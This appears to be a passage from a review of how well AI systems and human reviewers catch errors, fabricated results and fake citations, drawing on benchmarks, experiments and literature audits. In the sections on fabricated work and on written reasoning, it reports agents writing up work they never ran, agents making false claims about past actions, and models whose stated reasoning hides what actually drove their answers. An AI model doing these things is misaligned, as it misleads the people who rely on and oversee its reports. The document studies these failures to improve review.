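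Both models are old, and stronger ones find far more errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. They compared a single prompt with OpenAIReview, a program that reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. The table shows GPT-5.5's detection rates on 24 papers.

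| Planted error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to the mathematics | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| **All errors** | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The running summary helped most with errors that a reader can catch only by remembering earlier passages. It hardly helped with flipped signs and altered subscripts, which were the hardest to find. The figures for broken reasoning probably come from about ten errors, since every system's rate is a multiple of 10 percent. The researchers inspected 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be clear errors, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

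Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and got a similar result. GPT-5.5 caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and the weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as altering it.

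All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Litvak had removed from one paper its preregistration details (a public plan filed before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Their absence would lead a careful reviewer to ask whether the authors had run many analyses and reported only the best.

To test AI reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, broke the links between results, conclusions and findings in nearly 150 papers. In one paper, they changed "outperforms text-only baselines and prior speech LLM methods" to "outperforms all existing models", which the experiments did not show. The edits had no significant effect on how negative the AI-written reviews were, how much they discussed soundness or what scores they gave.

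*ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 of these altered papers that counted an error as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. The best system found 27 percent of the errors. In some failures, the model had identified the error in its working log but left it out of the review. An editor would therefore do better to ask for a list of errors separate from the review.

Long lists of comments bring false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which roughly seven matched planted errors. Some of the others must point to real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not check. At five minutes per comment, reviewing all of them would take more than four hours per paper. Nguyen and colleagues also put OpenAIReview online and examined the 283 comments that users disliked. They classified 38.5 percent as false positives and another 17.3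 percent as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5 percent of all comments, so these figures do not give the overall false positive rate.

### Accounts of work that nobody did

An invented experiment may leave no evidence in the text, unlike a planted contradiction, because the author can keep the story consistent. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with made-up results and no experiments, then had three OpenAI models review them. The researchers set the acceptance threshold using real ICLR submissions, about 32 percent of which the conference had accepted. At that threshold, the AI reviewers accepted 67 percent of the fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary gains. At a more lenient threshold, they accepted 82 percent, the figure most often quoted. No real conference accepted these papers, as *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026)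 points out.

The reviewers sometimes raised concerns about a paper and recommended acceptance anyway. The model o3 raised integrity concerns about 38 percent of the papers with extraordinary gains, but still gave a third of the papers it flagged an acceptance-level score. Jiang and colleagues then added a required fabrication check to the review prompt and tested it on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers flagged rose from 57 to 86 percent, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. The acceptance rates seem to cover real and fabricated papers together, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved.

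When o3 was asked only to look for fabrication, it flagged 98 percent of the fabricated papers but also 84 percent of the real ones. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, though a model given only the paper still cannot look up whether the experiment took place.

Bad reasoning is much easier to detect with access to logs and code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) built sets of AI-run projects, half of which had a hidden fault, such as training on the test data or running several experiments and reporting only the best. They gave a language model either a project's paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

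| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of a metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best run | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| **Overall** | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives later figures of 53.7 and 81.5 percent for the same comparison. Even with the logs, Luo and colleagues' auditor caught 78.3 percent of the faulty projects but wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound ones. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22 percent of the auditor's flags would be correct. The test also assumes honest logs, because when the researchers planted a fault in the code, they changed the logs to match, which a dishonest author would not do.

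The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied came from a larger test by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Into the Unknown*. A model with access to the code and logs judged all 135 papers and failed 114 on integrity, most often because the paper reported work the agent had never done, described methods that did not match its code, or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's, but none from the other six agents did.

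The standard was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 469 failures among 2,376 items, or about 20 percent. Items comparing the paper with the code failed 52 percent of the time, while items checking for hard-coded results failed 1 percent. That pattern looks more like careless reporting than deliberate fraud.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the top-scoring agent, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rejudge 30 of the papers with the same rubric. Opus also rated the OpenAI agents' papers cleanest, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for their lead. But it passed 12 papers where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so a single judge's pass rate is a weak basis for rejecting someone's work.

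Agents also misreport routine actions. In the simulated marketplace in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), 84.5 percent of the agents' false claims were about past actions, mainly payments and deliveries. The agents could have checked payments in a bank ledger, but often did not. They had no tool to confirm past deliveries, yet they looked at current stock just before 51.4 percent of their false delivery claims, compared with 15.9 percent of the true ones. So when a log shows a check just before a claim, the reviewer still has to ask whether that check could have shown whether the claim was true.

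### Methods for checking an argument

**Step-by-step checking** makes the reviewer look at each inference separately. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the model to quote a few sentences, analyse them, and continue through the whole proof without filling any gaps itself. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores checkers both on whether they call a proof wrong and on whether they find the first step that makes it unreliable. Finding that step matters because a checker can reject a bad proof for the wrong reason.

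In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block, assuming that any earlier results the block relies on are true. In one competition proof, a block established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later block treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, so the step fails.

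On 200 AI-written competition proofs, the block method and an ordinary check of the whole proof each found about 90 percent of the wrong steps, but the block method raised fewer false alarms. In 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected them, it also found more of the 109 errors than the ordinary check did. Both tests used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

Checking each step can't reveal a fact that the author left out or a false premise that the reviewer accepts. The model can also make mistakes in the rewriting, by repairing a gap without flagging it or by introducing a new one.

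**Recomputing the figures** can expose an impossible result without requiring the reviewer to judge the argument. Suppose a paper reports a mean of 3.47 for 20 people who answered in whole numbers. Their total must be a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 0.05, and 3.47 is impossible. This check is called the GRIM test. A program called statcheck similarly recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a survey of roughly 250,000 p-values in which statcheck found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers, so an inconsistency alone is poor evidence of fabrication. With the raw data, a reviewer can rerun the whole analysis. But invented data can be consistent, and a correctly calculated analysis may still be the wrong one for the paper's question.

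**Asking for the strongest counterargument** directs attention to what the author did not discuss. For the tenant's brief, a reviewer could ask a model to argue the landlord's side using only the attached documents, and the model should point out that the complaint concerned the heating. The planted-error tests did not measure this method separately. One system that Nguyen and colleagues tested, called "coarse", includes an adversarial check of proofs. It found 40 percent of the reasoning errors, compared with OpenAIReview's 70 percent, but it used a weaker model and made far fewer comments. A counterargument also needs checking, because a model told to object will usually do so even when the argument is sound. The model also can't use a document that only the other side has.

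**Comparing independent models** catches more errors because they miss different ones. The systems in Litvak's test caught 93 errors together, compared with 71 for the best one. The six models in Nguyen and colleagues' test reached 83.3 percent together, compared with 71.6 percent for GPT-5.5. But the combined results also include every model's false alarms. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers, though many comments were presumably duplicates. Requiring two models to agree would shorten the list but discard errors that only one had found. Neither approach catches faults that every model misses, such as the seven deletions.

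Running the same model again is a weaker substitute. Litvak found that three runs caught no additional errors. Barkallah and colleagues caught more errors by rejecting a proof if any of several runs found a fault, but this also produced more false alarms.

**Machine-checked proof** is the most conclusive test for reasoning that can be formalized. The author or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. A person still has to check the translation, because if the formal statement is weaker than the paper's theorem, the program will accept a valid proof of the weaker statement. The program also cannot establish facts about the world, such as whether a landlord knew about a hazard.

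### What a model's written reasoning shows

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer given these steps as a justification may assume they record how the model reached its conclusion. A standard test of that assumption is to add a hint that points to a particular answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also describes "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer, so a long explanation is poor evidence of careful thought.

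*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two questions about a model's written reasoning: whether the steps contain enough to reach the answer, and whether the model used them. An explanation invented afterwards can easily pass the first test because the model wrote it to fit the answer, so only the second test distinguishes it from real reasoning.

Researchers test whether a model uses its written reasoning by removing or altering the steps. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual methods, which include asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake, and replacing the steps with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.

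The same paper reports that larger models were generally more faithful in the 2023 study that introduced these tests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes that study as finding evidence of unfaithful reasoning, especially in larger models. At least one of these descriptions seems to misrepresent the study, but both would pass a check that the study exists.

Faithfulness also varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer, as it might in a long calculation. But a model can decide to refuse a permit in one step and then write plausible reasons for the refusal. *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise describes faithfulness as depending on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning, so a good result on mathematics problems is only weak evidence that reasoning about administrative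 decisions will be faithful.

A reviewer can still find mistakes in written reasoning, even if the model did not rely on it. But when the text doesn't mention an improper reason, that is only weak evidence that the reason played no part. *Position* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to change the factor the model called decisive and check whether the answer changes as its reasoning implies. If a model recommended refusing the permit because the stall was too wide, the reviewer can enter a narrower stall and leave everything else the same. If the model still recommends refusal, width was probably not the deciding factor.

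The reviewer should repeat the test several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The test requires the same model and the full original prompt, including any instructions the applicant never saw. If the recommendation changes, width mattered, but the neighbour's complaint may have mattered too, so the reviewer should also remove the complaint and run the test again. These tests do not work if the officer made the decision and used the model only to write the letter.

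### Is reasoning harder to check than citations?

Reasoning is harder to check when the evidence lies outside the document. Reviewers can catch most invented sources by searching a database, but no such database shows whether an author ran a reported analysis. Luo and colleagues' auditor, given only the paper, did barely better than chance.

Flags on reasoning can also take longer to settle. An editor can often clear a suspicious reference by finding the cited paper, but may need an expert in the field to judge whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' comparison, the two AI judges disagreed about 8 of 30 papers even though they had the same rubric and files.

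But reasoning can be easier to check than citations when the document contains everything the reviewer needs. Anyone can see that the complaint concerned the heating by reading the tenant's brief and its attachment, without a Westlaw subscription. GPT-5.5 found 85.2 percent of the experimental flaws in Nguyen and colleagues' test, while GPT-5 with search tools found only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers in the Princeton test of legal citations. The tests are too different to rank the two tasks, but they do show that citation errors are not always easier to find than reasoning errors.

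Mathematics is the clearest exception because a proof checker can establish that every step follows, whereas a failed search can't prove that a source doesn't exist. Even without formal proofs, models can find errors that specialists missed. FrontierMath is a set of 350 very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the problems, Epoch AI revised 135 and removed 12, which together made up 42 percent of the set.

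*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that a model can build its argument on a false claim without citing any wrong paper, so citation checks can miss the error. Giving the model a better library of papers would not fix such a proof, but a reviewer might catch the false claim by testing it on a simple case.

The permit refusal is harder to check than any of these, because the reason in the letter may be both true and enough to justify the refusal. To find out whether it was the officer's real reason, a reviewer would need to see the officer's decisions on similar stalls, or the messages in which the officer asked the chatbot for a reason.

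## Experiments with human reviewers

A person usually has to decide whether an error flagged by software is real, and people miss errors too. The ideal experiment would give judges, lawyers or peer reviewers AI-drafted documents with known fabrications and count how many they caught. The closest studies use human-written papers or ordinary court filings, or ask members of the public to check short AI answers, so their detection rates are only a rough guide to how many fabricated citations a judge or editor would catch.

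### How many errors trained reviewers find

Medical journals tested their reviewers with planted errors long before chatbots existed. Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998). Those who replied mentioned an average of two. Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 of the journal's reviewers three papers with nine major errors each (*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, 2008). The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training helped only slightly.

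These reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. They may have noticed more, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third. But the errors were in the methods, which reviewers usually read closely. They probably pay less attention to references, and NeurIPS reviewers let through all 100 fabricated ones that Ansari classified.

Law students with a checklist did much better. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 66 of them reviewed real California debt-collection cases where the creditor wanted to win by default. The files averaged 55 pages, and their defects were real. After 80 minutes of training, the students had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met each of seven legal requirements. Some worked alone, while others had an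 AI assistant that recommended an answer and quoted the file.

| Requirement | Defects | Found alone | Found with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the last payment date, and a claim filed in time | 35 | 91% | 97% |
| Proof of the debtor's address | 24 | 75% | 67% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 19 | 58% | 95% |
| Proof of the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 17 | 82% | 76% |
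| Proof of who has owned the debt | 9 | 56% | 56% |
| **All seven requirements** | 105 | 77% | 83% |

The totals are calculated from the published rates and include one defect in a requirement that the table leaves out. The students who worked alone also rejected about 11 percent of the items without a defect. Because only 7 percent of all items had a defect, about two-thirds of these students' flags were false alarms. A low defect rate increases the share of false alarms for human reviewers just as it does for software. With the assistant, about half of the flags were correct, and the average time per requirement fell from about 49 seconds to 36.

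Court staff work under worse conditions, with as little as four minutes per case and no such checklist in the court's standard procedure. In a random sample of 100 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The court had not rejected any of the 100 for failing the requirements the researchers examined.

### The source, passages from it, or an explanation

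The students' assistant combined quotations with a recommendation, so the study cannot show which of the two helped. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of help separately. It recruited 162 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and asked them to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Participants judged five answers per article, such as the location of the study and its main finding.

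About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The researchers had prompted a model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and checked them by hand. For an article about a Scottish study, one wrong answer gave the location as Alberta, Canada. Another gave the main finding as a 35 percent rise in breeding success, but the article reported that nest losses to predators had fallen from 53 to 22 percent.

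Each of the three groups had 54 people and one kind of help. Only one group could open and search the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that an ordinary search formula had selected for sharing the most relevant words with the answer. The last group saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
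| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Confidence in own judgement (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The rows for wrong answers caught and correct answers rejected are calculated from the averages above them. Write a for the share of correct judgements, c for the share of answers accepted and m for the share of wrong answers that people missed. If exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong, then

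m = (0.3 + c − a) / 0.6

For the explanation group, m is (0.3 + 0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6, or about 60 percent.

The groups behaved differently but did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. People with explanations accepted nearly every answer, and most answers were correct. If the groups behaved the same way when checking 1,000 answers, of which only 20 were wrong, the explanation group would have the highest accuracy of the three, at 97 percent, but would miss 12 of the 20 errors. The group with passages would miss about 4 errors but reject 155 correct answers, while readers of the whole article would reject 90. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a review method when errors are rare.

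The experiment excluded responses from people who had barely opened the material, so its detection rates do not cover the many busy reviewers who do not look at what they are reviewing.

### Why the explanations misled people

Much of the effect probably comes from how the researchers produced the explanations. They prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Its output sometimes contained objections anyway, and the researchers kept them. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. So participants took a justification of the answer as an independent check, and they had no article to check the facts against. Explanations from a model with neutral instructions might do less harm.

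Irons and colleagues offer a more general reason, based on older research into automation. When a machine recommends a decision instead of only gathering information for people to judge, they tend to pay less attention and know less about the case, so they catch fewer of its mistakes. The passages only provided information, while the explanations recommended an answer.

The explanation group trusted the AI's original answers more than the other groups did, although it did not trust its explanations more than they trusted their articles or passages. Participants who trusted the AI's answers more also accepted more of them (a correlation of 0.57). This does not prove that trust caused the acceptance, because participants answered the trust questions at the end, and someone who had just accepted 13 of 15 answers may well have concluded that the AI was reliable.

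For locations and technologies, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For longer answers, such as lists and summaries of the threats to an animal, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. People with passages also tended to do worse than those with the whole article, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm a correct answer. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

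The law students also had recommendations from a model, but they found slightly more defects than students working alone. Their assistant copied quotations from the file and discarded any it could not find there before writing its explanation. The students had the full file and could click through to the relevant page. This suggests that an explanation does less harm when the reader can easily check it, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

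### Having the evidence and using it

Showing people a source helps only if they read it carefully. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine AI answers each, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Some saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results, and some ran their own search.

| Average accuracy rating | Answer only | Google results supplied | Own search |
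|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Answer with a minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Answer with a major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more suspicious of wrong answers, whether they ran the searches themselves or were given the results. Even with the results, they rated answers with minor errors closer to accurate than inaccurate. About nine in ten of the search results contained a correct answer, so people often had the information they needed but did not make full use of it. People who ran their own searches were more confident in their ratings than those who were given results, but no better at spotting errors.

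Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but participants chose whether to check, so some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

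### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes several experiments on it. In one, people classified images while receiving advice that was right only half the time. Among those told the advice came from AI, people who viewed AI favourably did worse than those who did not. The difference disappeared when people believed the advice came from humans.

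Another experiment simulated drone warfare. Participants classified people in images as civilians or enemy combatants, then received a robot's opinion, which was random. Their first judgements were mostly right, but they usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had shown participants images of civilians and strike damage, and say that participants took the task seriously.

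Neither experiment involved documents. Participants in the study by Irons and colleagues did a more similar task, checking claims against a text, but they did not check citations. The idea that automation bias affects citation checking is therefore still an inference from similar tasks, though a reasonable one that fits Steven Schwartz's misplaced trust in ChatGPT in *Mata*.

Automation bias is easy to overuse as an explanation. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* blames it for rulings with invented quotations that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw. But a bad ruling alone cannot show whether the judge trusted a machine, ran out of time or did not know that anyone had used AI. These explanations call for different remedies, because a warning about AI would not help a judge who has no time to check.

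### Missing errors because they are rare

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, using an experiment modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. People who rarely find a target may stop expecting one and end their search too soon.

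This effect is less well supported for citation checking than automation bias is, because the evidence for it comes from people searching images. A baggage screener has to notice a shape in clutter, whereas a reviewer who looks up a reference gets a fairly clear result. The effect seems more likely when a reviewer skims a reference list for anything odd or reads a source to see whether it supports a claim.

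If the prevalence effect does apply, the experiments make reviewers look better than they are. Thirty percent of items were wrong in the study of AI answers and 7 percent in the law students' cases, but the figure may be 2 percent or lower in ordinary reference lists. The prevalence effect could explain why the California court rejected none of the six seriously defective cases, but so could the court having only four minutes per case.

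### What people say they check

Survey estimates of how often people verify AI output vary widely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. In the *GhostCite* survey, 86.7 percent of researchers who used AI said they verified its references.

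The same *GhostCite* survey gives reason to doubt that figure because 41.5 percent of its respondents also admitted to pasting in reference data without checking it. The researchers suspect that people exaggerated their diligence. Among the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 76.7 percent said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80 percent had never suspected a fake one. These admissions are more believable than claims of care because they make the respondent look worse, but even an honest reviewer cannot report how many fakes they failed to notice.

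In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 reviewers from among the authors at two computing conferences. Only 4.3 percent of the authors they contacted at one conference and 2.8 percent at the other completed the survey, so the respondents may care more about citations than those who didn't respond.

Their answers still help explain why reviewers skip checks. Of the 203, 88 percent named lack of time, 63 percent had trouble finding the exact statement in the source, and 40 percent could not always get access to the paper. They said they checked citations for methods most widely and gave less attention to background citations. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 other reviewers, some of whom said they skipped related work if it looked reasonable. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to check a fabricated reference in a paper's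 introduction.

Surveys also make it hard to separate cause from effect. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported verifying more often. The experience may have made them more careful, but students who verify more will also find more fabrications. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, which asked ChatGPT users about hallucinations, 49 percent said their trust had not changed and 31 percent said it had fallen a lot. Neither survey measured what people did with the next AI answer they received.

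### Review methods that the experiments support

**Showing passages** has the best support. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people given passages caught about as many errors as people given the whole article, and took 28 percent less time. When Fang and colleagues asked which tools would help, 72 of the 203 reviewers wanted one that finds the exact supporting passage, while 15 wanted a check that the source exists. Reviewers should still be able to open the full source, because passages can leave out information needed to confirm a longer claim.

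Summaries are a poor substitute for the original text. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave criminal justice students either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Students given the summary could not answer correctly or fully because it left out much of the decision's detail. A clerk who checks a brief against a summary could easily miss the same kind of detail.

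**Judging before seeing the machine's verdict** has weaker support. Participants in the drone experiment judged first, but when the robot disagreed, they changed most of their correct judgements. They might have deferred even more if they had seen its opinion at the start, so judging first may still help, but it is not enough. A court or journal could record the early judgement and require a reason for any change, preferably a quotation from the source. An editor could then at least see how often reviewers abandon correct decisions after seeing the software's verdict.

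Specific instructions work better than general warnings. *Scientific American* describes a Boston University experiment that warned students about ChatGPT's inaccurate summaries of academic sources and its trouble with complex mathematics. The warning made them significantly more likely to verify the summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the mathematics. Some students said they trusted AI with mathematics, and others blamed the time limit. A form with the question "Does the quoted sentence appear on the cited page?" therefore seems better than a reminder that AI makes mistakes. The law students' high detection rate with a checklist also suggests this, although that study had no group without one.

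Reviewers should not rely on a feeling that a document sounds machine-written to decide what to check. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to judge research abstracts. They could not reliably tell whether a person or a model had written each abstract, but were highly confident in their guesses. The study used a small model from 2024, and newer models probably write more convincingly.

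**Feedback and rewards** also help somewhat. Scientific American describes an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people deferred less to faulty AI when they learned the result after each item and earned cash for correct answers, but neither measure eliminated the problem. Reviewers rarely learn which fabrications they missed. An editor could provide this feedback by adding known fabrications to the reference lists they check. Adding one for every 50 original references would raise the share of fabricated references from 2 to about 4 percent and let the editor measure each reviewer's detection rate. The editor would have to record every planted reference and remove them all before publication.

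## Audits of published papers

Fabricated citations that reviewers miss appear in published papers, where anyone can look for them. Researchers have estimated how common they are in two ways. Some search for each cited source and decide whether it exists. Others measure the share of references that match no known work, subtract the corresponding share for the years before language models, and attribute the excess to fabrication.

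### Classifying each reference

The largest audit that classifies each reference appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues collected 2.47 million papers, dated January 2023 to February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, which points to a record in the main biomedical index.

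CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software fetched the record behind each identifier and compared it with the citation. The software then filtered out harmless differences and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the references that still looked wrong. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four had the title, and as an ordinary error if the paper existed under another identifier.

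The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and the share of affected papers rose steeply.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The checker's precision was 91 percent, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 are probably false alarms. The researchers did not estimate its detection rate, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). That rate could be low because the audit skipped the 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed record, so a fabricated reference can carry an identifier only by mistake. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspects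 that publishers' matching software attached most of the mistaken identifiers, and that the most blatant fakes are among the skipped references. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it fits the audit's design.

Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacks "considerable details about the methods". The researchers had validated their system on 500 records.

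Review articles had a 57 percent higher rate of fabricated citations than other papers, which is worrying because doctors and guideline writers rely on them. According to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a smaller audit, covering every subject, by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, which sells citation screening to publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one publication that did not seem to exist, 22 were false alarms, and 13 were unclear.

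If 65 in 4,000 is typical, about 1.6 percent of scholarly publications contain such a reference, or more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million. That rate is seven times the *Lancet* rate for 2025. It may be too low, because the journalists did not check a few hundred more publications that the software had marked as risky.

### Measuring the excess over earlier years

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* takes the other approach. Write N for the number of references in a period, u for the share that match no known work, and u₀ for the share that matched nothing before language models came into use. Then

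estimated fabrications = N × (u − u₀)

For example, suppose that 1.0 percent of references used to go unmatched and 1.4 percent do now. In a million references today, 14,000 are unmatched, and an estimated 4,000 of those are fabricated. The method cannot identify which ones, and can only estimate that each unmatched reference has about a 29 percent chance of being fabricated.

The researchers applied this to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). Unmatched references held roughly steady until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024.

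| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% |
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

Ordinary mistakes cancel out in this method. If the software misreads 1 percent of titles every year, that 1 percent is in both u and u₀. But any other change since 2022 that makes references harder to match will look like fabrication. Authors might, for instance, be citing more material that the indexes don't cover. The researchers have some evidence that AI is responsible, since the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers followed the same pattern.

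Their method can also miss a fabricated reference that other authors have copied, because it accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it.

The two methods produce very different estimates for much the same literature. The excess method estimates 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers. In the last quarter of 2025, that team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or about 0.013 percent of the references it checked, while the rate from the excess method is twenty times higher.

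Much of the gap probably comes from the references without PubMed identifiers. Some may come from real papers whose titles a language model garbled. Those titles match nothing in an index, but a person could still trace the papers. The true rate for PubMed Central is therefore probably between the two figures.

### How many get past moderators and journals

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* also estimates how well existing checks work. Manuscripts that arXiv moderators rejected had 4.5 times the fabrication rate of those they accepted, but 78.8 percent of the fabricated references still got through moderation. These figures show only how many fabricated references moderators stop as a side effect of rejecting weak papers, because the moderators were not trying to audit references.

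Journals stopped an even smaller share of fabricated references. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the fabricated references were still there. Rates were noticeably lower in the most prestigious tenth of journals and higher in the least prestigious tenth, but did not vary consistently with prestige among the rest.

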